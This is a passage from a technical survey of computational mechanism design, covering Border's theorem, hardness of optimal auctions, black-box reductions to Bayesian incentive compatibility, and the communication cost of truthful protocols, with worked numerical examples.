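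*Border's theorem*, which Kim Border first proved in 1991, shows that checks of this kind are sufficient. For each bidder i, choose any set Sᵢ of types. The interim chances are feasible if and only if, for every such choice,

Σᵢ Σ fᵢ(tᵢ)Qᵢ(tᵢ) ≤ 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ(Sᵢ)),

where the inner sum runs over the types in Sᵢ, and fᵢ(Sᵢ) is their total probability. The left side is the probability that the winner has one of the chosen types, and the right side is the probability that any bidder has one.

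With two similar bidders, BIC ensures that a high type wins at least as often as a low type. The theorem then reduces to two conditions, Q_H ≤ 3/4 and Q_H + Q_L ≤ 1. Winning chances of Q_H = 0.7 and Q_L = 0.3 satisfy both. An auction achieves them if a high type beats a low type nine times in ten and a coin toss decides ties.

We can now solve a small design problem by hand, in which the low type values the item at 2 and the high type values it at 3. The low type takes part only if T_L ≤ 2Q_L, and the high type reports honestly only if 3Q_H − T_H ≥ 3Q_L − T_L. The seller raises the payments until both conditions hold with equality, so T_L = 2Q_L and T_H = 3Q_H − Q_L. Expected revenue from the two bidders is T_L + T_H = 3Q_H + Q_L. Border's conditions limit this to 3 × 3/4 + 1/4 = 2.5, which the seller achieves by always selling to a bidder with the higher value. The weights 3 and 1 are the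 two-type version of Myerson's virtual values.

For 10 bidders with 5 types each, there are 2⁵⁰ ways to choose the sets, or more than a million billion. However, *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem* (Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden, 2015) reports that two groups of researchers independently found polynomial-time methods for checking feasibility. If the bidders are alike, five checks are enough. The seller ranks the types by their chance of winning and checks the first type, then the first two, and so on.

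### Revenue as welfare with altered values

*Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2012) extends the method to several items and to restrictions on who may receive what. It assumes that bidders are *additive*, meaning they value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, and shows that a designer who can maximise welfare can also maximise revenue.

The connection exists because the set of feasible reduced forms is convex. If a designer tosses a coin to choose between two mechanisms, the resulting reduced form is the average of theirs. An algorithm can optimise over a convex set if it can find the set's furthest point in any given direction. Here, a direction gives a weight to every combination of bidder, type and item, and the furthest point is the reduced form of the mechanism with the highest expected total weight. A designer can run this mechanism one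 profile at a time by replacing the reported values with the weights and allocating the items to maximise the total weight. VCG does the same calculation with the real values.

Cai and colleagues call such an allocation rule a *virtual VCG* rule and show that every feasible auction has the same reduced form as some lottery over these rules. In the example with two bidders, a lottery over two rules produces the chances of 0.7 and 0.3. The designer gives a high type more weight than a low one with probability 0.8, and otherwise gives them the same weight and tosses a coin. A high type then wins with probability 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.7.

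To run the best auction, the designer collects the reports, draws one of the rules, applies it and charges the interim payments. Myerson's auction for one item converts values into virtual values in one fixed way, whereas an auction of several items may need a lottery over several conversions. In either case, the designer needs only an algorithm for welfare maximisation and does not have to know how it works.

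Computing a rule's exact averages may require summing over exponentially many profiles, but a designer can estimate them from randomly drawn types. According to Gopalan and colleagues, this general approach yields, in polynomial time, a mechanism whose revenue is within any fixed ε of the maximum and in which nobody can gain more than ε by lying.

### Where exact descriptions stop

Gopalan and colleagues show that such small errors are unavoidable in most of these settings. In their simplest example, a town is considering a bridge. Resident i values the bridge at either 0 or a known amount aᵢ, with equal probability. The virtual value is aᵢ for a resident who wants the bridge and −aᵢ for one who does not. The revenue-maximising rule is therefore to build when the residents who want the bridge have the larger total aᵢ. This rule is easy to apply, but its exact expected revenue is hard to compute.

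The revenue is half the average size of ±a₁ ± a₂ ± … ± aₙ over all choices of signs. For three residents with amounts 3, 2 and 1, the eight sums are ±6, ±4, ±2, 0 and 0. Their average size is 3, so revenue is 1.5. Now add a fourth resident with an amount of 0.5. The average size of the non-zero sums doesn't change, because adding and subtracting 0.5 cancel out. But each sum of zero now has size 0.5, so revenue rises by half of 0.5 × 2/8, or 0.0625. This increase shows that two of the eight choices of signs give zero, so two of the eight ways to divide the three amounts between two sides give equal totals.

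Counting the equal divisions of a long list of numbers is *#P-hard*. A fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would let us quickly count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and researchers believe it is much harder.

A useful analogue of Border's theorem would make exact revenue much easier to compute than this. Like Border's theorem, it could contain exponentially many inequalities, as long as a computer could recognise and test each one quickly. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no such analogue exists for public projects unless the *polynomial hierarchy*, a ladder of complexity classes built on NP, collapses to a low level, which few researchers expect. The same is true when each bidder wants one particular pair of items, and when each bidder wants at most one of several items. Exact descriptions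 exist for a single item, for identical units when each bidder wants only one, and for several items with additive bidders.

### Two items

The enormous size of the dominant-strategy program does not prove that the problem is hard. For a single item, Myerson's formula makes the program unnecessary. For two items, Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, prove that BIC and DSIC do differ in difficulty. Their buyers are additive, and all values are independent draws from one distribution with K possible values. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute the highest revenue under BIC. Under DSIC with ex post participation, computing the highest revenue is #P-hard, and so is constructing an auction that achieves it.

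A buyer has only K² types, so the Bayesian program in reduced form is small, and the designer can check feasibility separately for each item. Under DSIC, the designer faces exponentially many combinations of rivals' types, which Liu and colleagues use to encode a counting problem. In their construction, some buyers want both items and others want only one. A buyer who wants both has nearly equal chances of winning each, and these chances depend on the item that is scarcer after the single-item buyers take their share. The scarcer item is the one whose single-item buyers take more in total. If we gradually increase the amount that one type of single-item buyer takes, the scarcer item switches when the two totals are equal. The rate of change of revenue jumps at that point, and we can work out how many combinations of rivals have equal totals from the size of the jump.

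This hardness arises only when buyers can have many different values. For values that can only be high or low, Liu and colleagues give an explicit optimal DSIC auction for any number of buyers and items, extending Yao's result for two items. The auction gives each item that somebody values highly to a buyer who values it highly. It gives the remaining items together to the buyer with the most items that nobody else values highly, if this number reaches a reserve. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou found an explicit optimal auction for the same setting under BIC.

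### One buyer and many items

With a single buyer, BIC and DSIC are the same condition, because there are no rivals to average over. Finding the best mechanism is still hard when there are many items. Suppose the buyer is additive and each of 30 items independently takes one of two values. Ninety numbers describe the prior, but the buyer has more than a billion possible types, and a linear program needs variables for each type.

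*The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2012) gives examples in which the best mechanism is complicated even with two items. If each item is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, selling them separately earns 2, while selling both together for 3 earns 2.25. If each is worth 0 or 1, selling them separately earns 1, while selling them only as a bundle earns at most 0.75. If the first is worth 1 or 2 and the second 1 or 3, the best menu offers both items for 4 and a lottery ticket for 2.5 that gives the buyer the first item for certain and the second with probability 1/2. A buyer with values 2 and 1 buys the ticket, a buyer who values the second item at 3 buys the bundle, and a buyer with values 1 and 1 buys nothing. Expected revenue is 2.625, compared with 2.5 for the best menu without lotteries.

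Daskalakis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find and run an optimal auction in expected polynomial time, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve #P-hard problems. This holds even for one additive buyer whose values for the items are independent and each take one of two amounts. It is #P-hard even to tell whether optimal mechanisms always or never give a certain item to a certain type of buyer, when one of the two is guaranteed to be true.

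The result covers every auction format, including those in which the buyer does not report truthfully. It counts the buyer's and seller's computation together, because otherwise a seller could make the design look easy by leaving the hard calculation to the buyer. Switching from dominant strategies to equilibrium therefore does not make the problem easier here.

A simple optimal mechanism can also be hard to find. In *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms for an Additive Buyer*, Chen, Matikas and colleagues (2017) prove that finding the best mechanism without lotteries is #P-hard, even when the seller knows that it consists of a price for each item and a price for the full set. The problem becomes easy if the items' values all come from the same two-valued distribution, or if the number of items is fixed.

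Liu and colleagues show that the single-buyer problem is hard again when identically distributed items can take many values, even if the best mechanism is one of two known prices for the full set. Their proof starts from a tie between two prices. Suppose two items are each worth 1.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. A price of 3 for both always leads to a sale and earns 3. A price of 4 leads to a sale with probability 3/4, so it also earns 3 on average. If the items occasionally take one of many values in between, the better price depends on how many combinations of these new values add up to at least 4. Counting them is easy with two items, but #P-hard for a similar tie with many items.

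### Mechanisms without lotteries

A linear program may return a lottery, but some designers need a definite outcome for every set of reports. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Mechanism Design* proves that, for decisions without payments, finding the welfare-maximising mechanism without lotteries is NP-complete under both the dominant-strategy and the Bayesian standard, even with two participants. If lotteries are allowed, a linear program solves the problem in polynomial time under both standards for any fixed number of participants.

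The two hardness proofs reflect the difference between the standards. Under BIC, a participant will tolerate a bad outcome in some cases if the average is good enough. The designer must choose the cases in which to use up this limited tolerance, which is like packing the most valuable items into a knapsack with a weight limit. Under DSIC, a good outcome in one case can make lying profitable in another. The designer must find a large set of cases that do not conflict, which is also NP-hard in general.

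Lotteries can also improve the outcome. In an example from the same paper, Alice has two equally likely types, Bob has one, and they must choose among three outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, type A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Alice, type B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Welfare would be highest with outcome 3 for type A and outcome 1 for type B, but type A would then claim to be type B and gain 1. The best mechanism without lotteries chooses outcome 2 for type A and achieves average welfare of 5. Tossing a coin between outcomes 2 and 3 for type A raises average welfare to 5.5 and gives her an expected value of 1, just enough that she gains nothing by lying.

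Lotteries also matter when a seller with one item faces correlated bidders. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos (2010), in *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*, require DSIC and ex post participation and do not let the seller pay bidders, which excludes Crémer and McLean's side bets. They treat each possible sale to a bidder as a point in a network and weight it by the revenue it adds. Two sales conflict if together they would commit the seller to giving the item to two bidders in some case. The best deterministic auction is the set of sales with the highest total weight and no conflicts.

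With two bidders, every conflict is between a sale to one and a sale to the other, so the conflicts form a two-sided network, for which fast algorithms exist. With three or more bidders, the problem is NP-complete, and even getting close to the optimum is hard. Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg (2010), in *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy*, consider auctions with lotteries instead, for which a linear program finds the optimum in time polynomial in the number of profiles that can occur.

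Conitzer's *Open problem* (2026) asks a similar question about balanced budgets, first posed in 2015. Can a polynomial-time algorithm find the best mechanism that uses no lotteries, is DSIC, leaves nobody worse off ex post and has payments that always sum to zero? No such algorithm exists unless P = NP, because the problem is now known to be NP-hard. In *Even more on AI and math*, Conitzer recounts that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proved this in nearly an hour, after a prompt from computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell. That proof takes more than seven pages, and Conitzer found it so hard to follow that he wrote a two-page proof of a slightly stronger result. His variants of the problem, including one that replaces DSIC with BIC, apparently remain open, so it is not yet known whether the Bayesian standard would make this task easier.

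## Turning an algorithm into a truthful mechanism

When finding the best outcome is NP-hard even with honest reports, a designer usually has to use an *approximation algorithm*, which runs quickly and comes within some factor of the optimum. Participants may benefit from lying to such an algorithm. A *black-box reduction* is a general method for turning any such algorithm into a truthful mechanism that performs almost as well. The designer can run the algorithm on any input and see the output, but cannot examine how it works. If a standard of truthfulness allows such a reduction, imposing that standard makes the designer's problem only slightly harder.

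VCG payments do not make every algorithm truthful, because the proof that they work assumes that the designer finds the outcome with the highest welfare. Suppose a van holds ten crates. Alice wants to send ten and values this at 12, while Bob and Carol each want to send five and value this at 10. A greedy algorithm that loads the most valuable consignment first takes Alice's crates, for a welfare of 12, although taking Bob's and Carol's would give 20. If Bob claims a value of 13, the algorithm loads his crates and then Carol's. His VCG payment is 12 − 10 = 2, so he gains 8 by lying.

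Different payments would make this algorithm truthful. A higher report never causes a bidder to lose, so the designer can charge each winner the lowest report that would still have won, which is 12 for Bob. If a higher report can lower a bidder's chance of winning, there may be no payments that make the algorithm truthful, in which case the designer has to change the allocation as well.

### Averaging over intervals

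*Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Hartline and Lucier, 2009) solves this problem for BIC mechanisms when types are single-parameter and the objective is expected welfare. Suppose a bidder's value for a service is 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability. The table shows the interim chance that the algorithm serves each type, before and after the paper's repair.

| Value | Original chance | Repaired chance | Expected payment after repair |
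|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The original chance of service is lower at value 3 than at value 2, so no payments can make the algorithm BIC. When the bidder reports 2 or 3, the designer tosses a coin to decide which of the two values to enter into the algorithm. Both types then have a 0.6 chance of being served. The bidder's expected value from the service rises from 1.0 to 1.1, because type 3 is served more often and type 2 less often.

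With the coin toss, the values entered have the same distribution as the true values, so the other bidders' interim chances stay the same and the designer can repair each bidder's chances separately. Entering 2 every time would use the type the algorithm serves most often, but the algorithm would then receive 2 too often and never receive 3, which could change the other bidders' chances.

One repair can make another necessary. If the original chance for value 1 were 0.9, averaging the top two types would leave each at 0.6, below the lowest type's 0.9. The designer would then have to average all three, giving each a chance of 0.7.

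For continuous values, let F(z) be the probability that the value is at most z. Rank the types from lowest to highest, and let G(q) be the total chance of service that goes to the lowest fraction q of types. The interim chance never falls exactly when G is convex. The designer draws the highest convex curve that never rises above G, and averages over each interval where this curve lies strictly below G. If values lie between 0 and 1, the bidder's expected value from the service is

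∫₀¹ [G(1) − G(F(z))] dz,

since service to a bidder with value v counts once for every z below v. The new curve has the same end point as G and is never higher, so the repair cannot reduce this integral. Myerson's ironing uses the same geometry, but it applies it to virtual values before the allocation, and Hartline and Lucier show that the two procedures can produce different auctions.

The designer usually has to estimate the interim chances by running the algorithm on types drawn from the prior. Small errors in these estimates could leave a bidder's chance falling slightly as the bidder's value rises. Hartline and Lucier therefore group values into intervals and occasionally run a different rule, which picks one bidder at random and serves that bidder with a probability that rises from interval to interval. These increases outweigh the errors, so the result is exactly BIC. With values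 between 0 and 1, the procedure loses at most ε of expected welfare and takes time proportional to about n⁵/ε⁵ for n bidders. The designer can charge a random payment with the right average instead of calculating the integral in the payoff formula. This takes at most two extra runs per bidder on average.

Bidders cannot always make this repair by adjusting their bids. Hartline and Lucier consider an item whose value to each of n bidders is some very large X with probability 1/n, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Their algorithm gives the item to the highest bidder unless somebody reports a value of at most 1/n², in which case the highest of these low reports wins. When bidders report honestly, such low values are rare and the algorithm does well. But if losers pay nothing and winners never pay more than they bid, then in every equilibrium nearly everybody reports 1/n². The winner is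 then almost random, and expected welfare falls by a factor of about n.

### Matching replicas to surrogates

Types with several parameters have no natural order, so the designer has no intervals to average over. Suppose a participant is equally likely to be type A or type B. The algorithm's outcome on input A is worth 1 on average to type A and 2 to type B. Its outcome on input B is worth 6 to type A and 4 to type B. Without payments, type A would gain 5 by lying and type B would lose only 2, so no payments can make both honest. But the designer can enter B when the participant reports A, and A when the participant reports B. This swap raises the participant's expected value from 2.5 to 4, and truthful reporting is best if the participant pays between 2 and 5 more for the outcome on input B than for the outcome on input A.

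Bei and Huang (2010), in *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments*, extend this idea to any finite list of types. They match reported types to types entered into the algorithm to maximise the participant's expected value, while keeping the probability of entering each type unchanged. The prices that support this matching make truthful reporting optimal. An algorithm passes their test for BIC if matching every type to itself already gives the highest total value, which is Rochet's cycle condition in another form.

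Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian independently found a version that also handles continuous types, called *replica–surrogate matching*. Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017), in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, describe the procedure, which the designer carries out separately for each participant. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Draw m − 1 types from the participant's prior and insert the reported type among them at a random position. These m types are the replicas.
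2. Draw another m types from the same prior. These are the surrogates.
3. For each replica and each surrogate, find what the replica would expect to gain from the algorithm's outcome if the surrogate were entered as the participant's type.
4. Match replicas to surrogates one to one so that the total of these values is as high as possible.
5. Enter the surrogate matched to the real participant into the algorithm, and charge that participant the VCG payment for the matching.

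The matching is a welfare-maximising allocation of surrogates to replicas, so VCG payments make truthful reporting optimal. The replicas all come from the same distribution and the real one is placed at random among them, so each surrogate is equally likely to be the one that the designer enters. The algorithm therefore still receives types drawn from the prior, and the other participants notice no difference.

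Welfare stays close to the original if most replicas have a similar surrogate available. The number of draws needed depends on the *doubling dimension* Δ of the set of types, roughly the number of independent ways they can vary. Dughmi and colleagues cite a result that m = 1/(2ε^(Δ+1)) draws are enough to limit each participant's loss to 2ε if values lie between 0 and 1. For a loss of 0.1, the formula gives 4,000 draws in two dimensions and about 100 trillion in ten.

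Step 3 also causes a problem because the values are averages over the other participants' types, and computing them exactly can be #P-hard. The designer can estimate them from samples, but then participants may have a small reason to lie. Dughmi and colleagues illustrate this with two urns. Suppose urn A contains only a prize worth 2 to the participant, while urn B contains a prize worth 1 with probability 0.51 and a prize worth 3 with probability 0.49, so its average value is 1.98. If the designer draws one prize from urn B to decide which urn is better, an honest participant gets urn B 49% of the time. By claiming that the prize worth 3 is worthless, she always gets urn A and gains about 0.01 on average. Drawing more prizes makes choosing the worse urn less likely but doesn't rule it out.

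Bei and Huang's mechanism has the same weakness. If each estimate is within ε of the true value, no participant can gain more than 4ε by lying, and total welfare falls by at most 2nε. Bei and Huang report that Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian achieved exact BIC for finite sets of types. Exact BIC for continuous types with several parameters remained open until 2017.

### Coins with unknown biases

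Dughmi and colleagues solved it without estimates, by using a *Bernoulli factory*. This is a procedure that uses a coin with an unknown probability p of heads to simulate a coin whose probability of heads is exactly f(p), for a given function f. For example, if f(p) = p², one can toss the coin twice, without knowing p, and call the result heads if both tosses are heads.

They apply this to a *soft maximum*. Suppose there are m options, and option j has an unknown average value vⱼ between 0 and 1. Instead of always choosing the best option, the designer chooses option j with a probability xⱼ proportional to e^(λvⱼ), where a larger λ favours the best option more strongly. These probabilities maximise

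Σ xⱼvⱼ − (1/λ) Σ xⱼ ln xⱼ.

If the participant's expected payment is (1/λ) Σ xⱼ ln xⱼ plus a constant, where xⱼ is the probability of option j, her payoff is her expected value minus (1/λ) Σ xⱼ ln xⱼ, minus the constant. An honest report leads to the probabilities that maximise this payoff, so she cannot gain by lying. The expected value is at most (ln m)/λ below the value of the best of the m options.

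The designer still has to draw an option with exactly these probabilities without knowing the values. A sample value can serve as a coin: if a prize drawn from an option is worth 0.7, toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. Over many draws, the chance of heads is exactly the option's average value v. To get a coin with probability e^(λ(v−1)), draw a whole number K from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, toss the option's coin K times, and call the result heads if every toss is heads. The probability of this is

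Σₖ e^(−λ) (λᵏ/k!) vᵏ = e^(λ(v−1)).

Finally, the designer runs a *Bernoulli race*. The designer picks an option at random, tosses its new coin, and chooses that option if the coin shows heads. Otherwise, the designer starts again with another random pick. In each round, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its coin's chance of heads, so the final probabilities are exactly those of the soft maximum.

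This race can be extremely slow. If λ is 100 and every option is worth 0.5, each coin shows heads with probability e⁻⁵⁰, and the race takes more than a billion trillion rounds on average. Adding the same amount to every value leaves the soft maximum unchanged, so Dughmi and colleagues first raise all the values until the highest is close to 1. This requires coins whose probability of heads is the sum of two unknown probabilities. The known construction doubles a coin's probability of heads, which is impossible when that probability is exactly 1/2. The doubled coin would always have to show heads, but a fair coin can produce any finite sequence of tosses, including those that must give tails when the probability is lower. Shrinking the values slightly avoids this case. The faster race needs about λ⁴m² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

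In replica–surrogate matching, replicas compete for surrogates, so each surrogate also needs a price. Dughmi and colleagues let each surrogate accept several replicas and process the replicas one by one. They match each replica to a surrogate using a soft maximum of value minus price, and raise the prices of surrogates that earlier replicas have taken. The resulting mechanism is exactly BIC and loses at most ε of welfare per participant. For a fixed doubling dimension, its running time is polynomial in 1/ε and the number of participants.

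### Where reductions fail

These repairs preserve an algorithm's average welfare but can make it perform badly on particular inputs. In an example by Hartline and Lucier, bidder 1's value is 1 or 100, bidder 2's is 10, 1,000 or 1,001, and both can be served. The algorithm always achieves at least 10/11 of the maximum welfare, but it serves bidder 1 less often when his value is 100. Averaging his two types raises expected welfare by 8.25 overall, but when the values are 100 and 10, it lowers expected welfare from 100 to 55, out of a possible 110.

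Averaging also fails for objectives that are not sums over the participants. Hartline and Lucier consider five machines that share ten equal jobs, where the aim is to minimise the *makespan*, the time until the last machine finishes. Four machines can do two jobs an hour, and the fifth can do one or two, with equal probability. If the fifth machine is fast, the algorithm gives each machine two jobs and the work takes one hour. If it is slow, the algorithm gives the machines 6, 1, 0, 0 and 3 jobs, in that order, and the work takes three hours. The fifth machine therefore gets more work when it is slow. Averaging removes this pattern by sometimes using the schedule for a fast machine when the machine is slow, and vice versa, but this raises the average makespan from 2 hours to 2.25.

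*On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design* (Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier, 2011) proves that no efficient black-box reduction to BIC preserves makespan, even approximately, and even with single-parameter types. *Bayesian Truthful Mechanisms for Job Scheduling from Bi-criterion Approximation Algorithms* (2014) describes a reduction that works, but it needs a more capable algorithm, one that can minimise makespan plus a cost for each assignment of a job to a machine.

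Chawla and her co-authors also showed that, without a prior, every efficient reduction to DSIC worsens some algorithm's worst-case approximation ratio for welfare on some single-parameter problem by a factor polynomial in the number of participants. Suksompong (2017), in *On Black-Box Transformations in Downward-Closed Environments*, explains that their construction has only three feasible allocations and that it matters that the designer cannot leave out some of the people served.

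Suksompong shows that reductions still have limits when the designer may always serve fewer people. Suppose an algorithm nearly always serves group D, but for one special set of reports it serves group C, which then has slightly higher welfare. To preserve welfare, the mechanism must serve C for those reports. Now suppose one bidder who is in D but not in C reports a lower value. Under DSIC, the mechanism cannot serve this bidder, who lost with a higher report. It can no longer serve all of D, so it must serve members of C to match the algorithm's welfare, even though the algorithm now chooses D. After many such steps, the mechanism must still serve members of C, but the designer has no quick way to find out who they are, because recovering the special reports means guessing which of many low values to raise, and the number of combinations is exponential.

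This argument rules out preserving the algorithm's full welfare for every set of reports. A reduction can preserve a constant fraction of that welfare if each value is either low or high and the ratio of high to low is at least proportional to the number of bidders. *Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2011) gives a reduction that needs no prior and keeps essentially the same approximation ratio in symmetric single-parameter problems, where any feasible allocation remains feasible after the participants swap places.

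### One buyer and many goods

Even BIC reductions cannot always preserve welfare. Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos (2019), in *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors*, study one additive buyer with independent values for n goods. Only some bundles are feasible, and the designer can learn which ones only by running the algorithm. They prove that every reduction that makes polynomially many calls to the algorithm sometimes lowers expected welfare by a factor polynomial in n, which is roughly the fourth root of n in their construction.

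The algorithm in the proof supplies everything the buyer wants unless she wants many goods from T but too few from S, where S and T are hidden sets of goods that overlap slightly. In that case it supplies nothing. A buyer who wants exactly T also gets almost nothing from the mechanism, because the designer cannot find S and therefore cannot find a useful feasible bundle. But she could pretend to want S and receive the goods in the overlap. If she values each good highly enough, those few goods are worth more to her than all of S is worth to an ordinary buyer, so no payments can keep both honest unless the designer withholds most of S from the ordinary buyer. The designer cannot tell which requests create this temptation, so the mechanism must withhold goods from nearly everybody.

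This result is consistent with the positive ones, which measure the size of the problem differently. Bei and Huang's reduction takes time polynomial in the number of possible types, which grows exponentially with the number of goods. Gergatsouli and colleagues require time polynomial in the number of goods, so their theorem shows that dependence on the number of types is unavoidable. The earlier reductions are still efficient when the set of types is small, or when types are continuous but vary in only a few dimensions.

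### Averages over other participants

The number of participants, by contrast, causes little difficulty under BIC, because the designer can fix each bidder's interim chances of winning separately. Under DSIC, a bidder's chance of winning must not fall as his value rises, whatever the others report, and fixing this for one bidder can break it for another. Hartline and Lucier tried repeating the averaging until the condition held for every bidder, but found an example in which a bidder still wins with probability 0.47 when his value is low and 0.46 when it is high.

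The negative results of Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier concern worst-case ratios, while the BIC reductions preserve averages, so this does not prove that DSIC is harder when both standards are judged by expected welfare. In 2019, Gergatsouli and colleagues listed as an open question whether a DSIC reduction for single-parameter types can preserve a constant fraction of expected welfare. They conjectured that no reduction can preserve expected welfare in general, and proved an impossibility for a stricter standard, *maximal in distributional range*, which requires the lottery over outcomes for any set of reports to have at least as much expected welfare, measured by those reports, as the lottery for any other set. Their proof replaces the n goods in the previous construction with n bidders who each want one service, a setting in which BIC reductions work.

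Particular problems provide more direct evidence. Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer found that for combinatorial public projects, deterministic polynomial-time DSIC mechanisms do much worse than ordinary algorithms. Hartline and Lucier point out that the multi-parameter reductions remove this gap under BIC, so the difficulty comes from the dominant-strategy requirement. But in many single-parameter problems, such as auctions in which each bidder wants one particular bundle, DSIC mechanisms already match the best algorithms. An impossibility result for black-box reductions also leaves open whether a designer who knows a problem's structure can build a good mechanism for it directly.

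All the BIC reductions need independent types and samples from the right prior. In the example with three types, the coin toss assumes that values 2 and 3 are equally likely. If 3 is three times as likely as 2, the algorithm still receives the two values equally often. This may change the other bidders' interim chances and remove their reason to be honest.

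## How many bits each standard of truthfulness requires

A designer with a fast algorithm and suitable payments still has to obtain the participants' private information. Asking questions one at a time can take much less communication than having everyone report their full type, because the designer can choose each question based on earlier answers. But participants learn about one another during the exchange, and it may end before they have revealed enough to determine the payments.

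Computer scientists measure the length of such a conversation in bits. A *protocol* specifies who sends the next 0 or 1 after every possible sequence of earlier bits, and which outcome follows when the sequence ends. Its length is the number of bits in its longest possible run. The *communication complexity* of a decision rule is the length of the shortest protocol that carries it out when everyone is honest. The rule's BIC, EPIC and DSIC complexities are the lengths of the shortest protocols that also set payments and meet the corresponding standard. Fadel and Segal call the increase over the communication complexity the *communication cost of selfishness*. Every DSIC protocol is also EPIC, so the DSIC complexity is never below the EPIC complexity.

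### A three-bit auction

Suppose a designer wants to give an item to whichever of two people values it more. Alice's value is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Bob's can be any number between 0 and 5. If both are honest, three bits are enough, because Alice can send her value in two bits and Bob can then use one bit to say who should get the item.

Fadel and Segal show that no payments make this protocol EPIC. Alice's payment can depend only on what the protocol reveals, which is her report and who won. If Bob's value is 0.5, Alice wins whatever she reports, so she must pay the same amount for every winning report, or she would choose the one with the lowest payment. If his value is 4.5, she loses whatever she reports, so her payment when she loses must also be the same for every report. Alice therefore faces one fixed price for winning. If that price is 2.5 or less, Alice gains by reporting 4 when her value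 is 3 and Bob's is 3.5. If it is more than 2.5, she would rather report 1 and lose when her value is 2 and Bob's is 1.5.

The right price for Alice is roughly Bob's value, which he never reveals. No other three-bit protocol works either, but five bits are enough. Alice sends two bits as before, and Bob uses three to say which two neighbouring whole numbers his value lies between. If Alice wins, her price can then be any amount between those two numbers.

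Under BIC, the original three bits are enough. Suppose Bob's value is uniformly distributed. If Alice reports r and wins, she pays r/2, the average of Bob's values below r. If her value is v, she wins with probability r/5 and her expected gain is r(v − r/2)/5, which is highest when she reports truthfully (r = v). Bob can buy the item at the value Alice reported.

If types are independent, the same method works for every rule that some payments make EPIC. When the conversation ends, the designer charges each participant the average of the EPIC payments over all the types still possible. Under the EPIC payments, honesty is best whatever types the others have, so nothing a participant learns during the conversation can make lying profitable on average. Such a rule therefore requires the same number of bits under BIC as when participants are assumed to be honest. Fadel and Segal add that the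 payments can also balance the budget.

The gap between BIC and EPIC is wider if we count the average number of bits. Let both values be fractions with γ binary digits, with all such fractions equally likely. Alice and Bob can announce their digits one at a time until the digits differ, which shows whose value is higher. This takes at most four bits on average, however large γ is. An EPIC protocol often has to determine one of the values almost exactly to set the price, so the average number of bits it needs grows in proportion to γ.

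### The expert and the manager

Some rules that no payments can make EPIC need many extra bits to be made BIC. In Fadel and Segal's example, a manager wants one of k consequences, and an expert knows which of k actions produces each one. All ways of matching actions to consequences are equally likely. The expert also has private preferences over the actions, and the manager cannot observe the consequence until after the payments. If the expert is honest, the manager can name a consequence and the expert can name the action that produces it, which takes 20 bits when k is 1,024.

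A selfish expert would name the action she likes best. Payments cannot correct this, because they would have to offset preferences whose values may have infinitely many digits, too many to reveal in a finite conversation. The solution is to make the expert describe the entire matching before she hears what the manager wants. Any matching she reports then leads to each action with probability 1/1,024, so she has no reason to lie. But there are 1,024! possible matchings, and describing one takes about 8,770 bits.

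If the manager tries to save bits by hinting, for example, that the desired consequence is one of a certain 256, the expert can steer the choice towards actions she likes unless she has already said which 256 actions produce these consequences. She must therefore identify that set of actions before she hears the hint, which takes about 826 bits. Fadel and Segal prove that in every BIC protocol, with probability at least one half, the expert has to identify the actions for some set containing between a quarter and a half of the consequences, so the protocol uses at least 412 bits on average. As k grows, the number of bits needed rises with the logarithm of k if the agents are honest, but at least in proportion to k if the protocol must be BIC.

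The two standards require extra bits for different reasons. Under EPIC, participants must reveal enough to set the payments, but hiding information from them doesn't help, because honesty must be the best choice even for someone who knows everyone's type. Under BIC, payments require no extra bits when types are independent, but the protocol may have to hide from a participant which question is relevant, and the participant must then answer every question that might arise.

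### Why the increase is at most exponential

A protocol of b bits has at most 2ᵇ − 1 points at which a participant sends a bit. The designer can instead ask all participants to state at the same time what they would send at each of their own points, and then work out how the protocol would have run. This takes at most 2ᵇ − 1 bits.

In the new protocol, nobody learns anything before speaking, so it resembles a direct mechanism, except that it doesn't distinguish between types who would behave alike. The designer can pick one type from each such group and use its payments for the whole group. Under all three standards, the new protocol is therefore truthful whenever some payments make the rule truthful in a direct mechanism. For the three-bit auction, the bound is seven bits.

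The bound can fail when types are not private and independent. Suppose Alice owns a used car, and Bob values it slightly more than she does if he is a mechanic and slightly less if he is not. If Bob reports honestly, one bit from him is enough to decide who should have the car. Under EPIC, Bob's price must be close to Alice's value, so the protocol has to reveal that value almost to its last digit.

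Correlation can cause the same problem under BIC. Suppose Alice knows a string of m binary digits, the designer wants to know whether it contains an even number of ones, and Bob knows one randomly chosen digit. An honest Alice needs to send only one bit. A selfish Alice will be honest if she must report the entire string and pay a large fine when it contradicts Bob, but every protocol that keeps her honest requires at least log₂ m bits. Fadel and Segal suggest that Crémer and McLean's side bets may be impractical partly because they can require so much communication.

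### Buying a lottery with two bits

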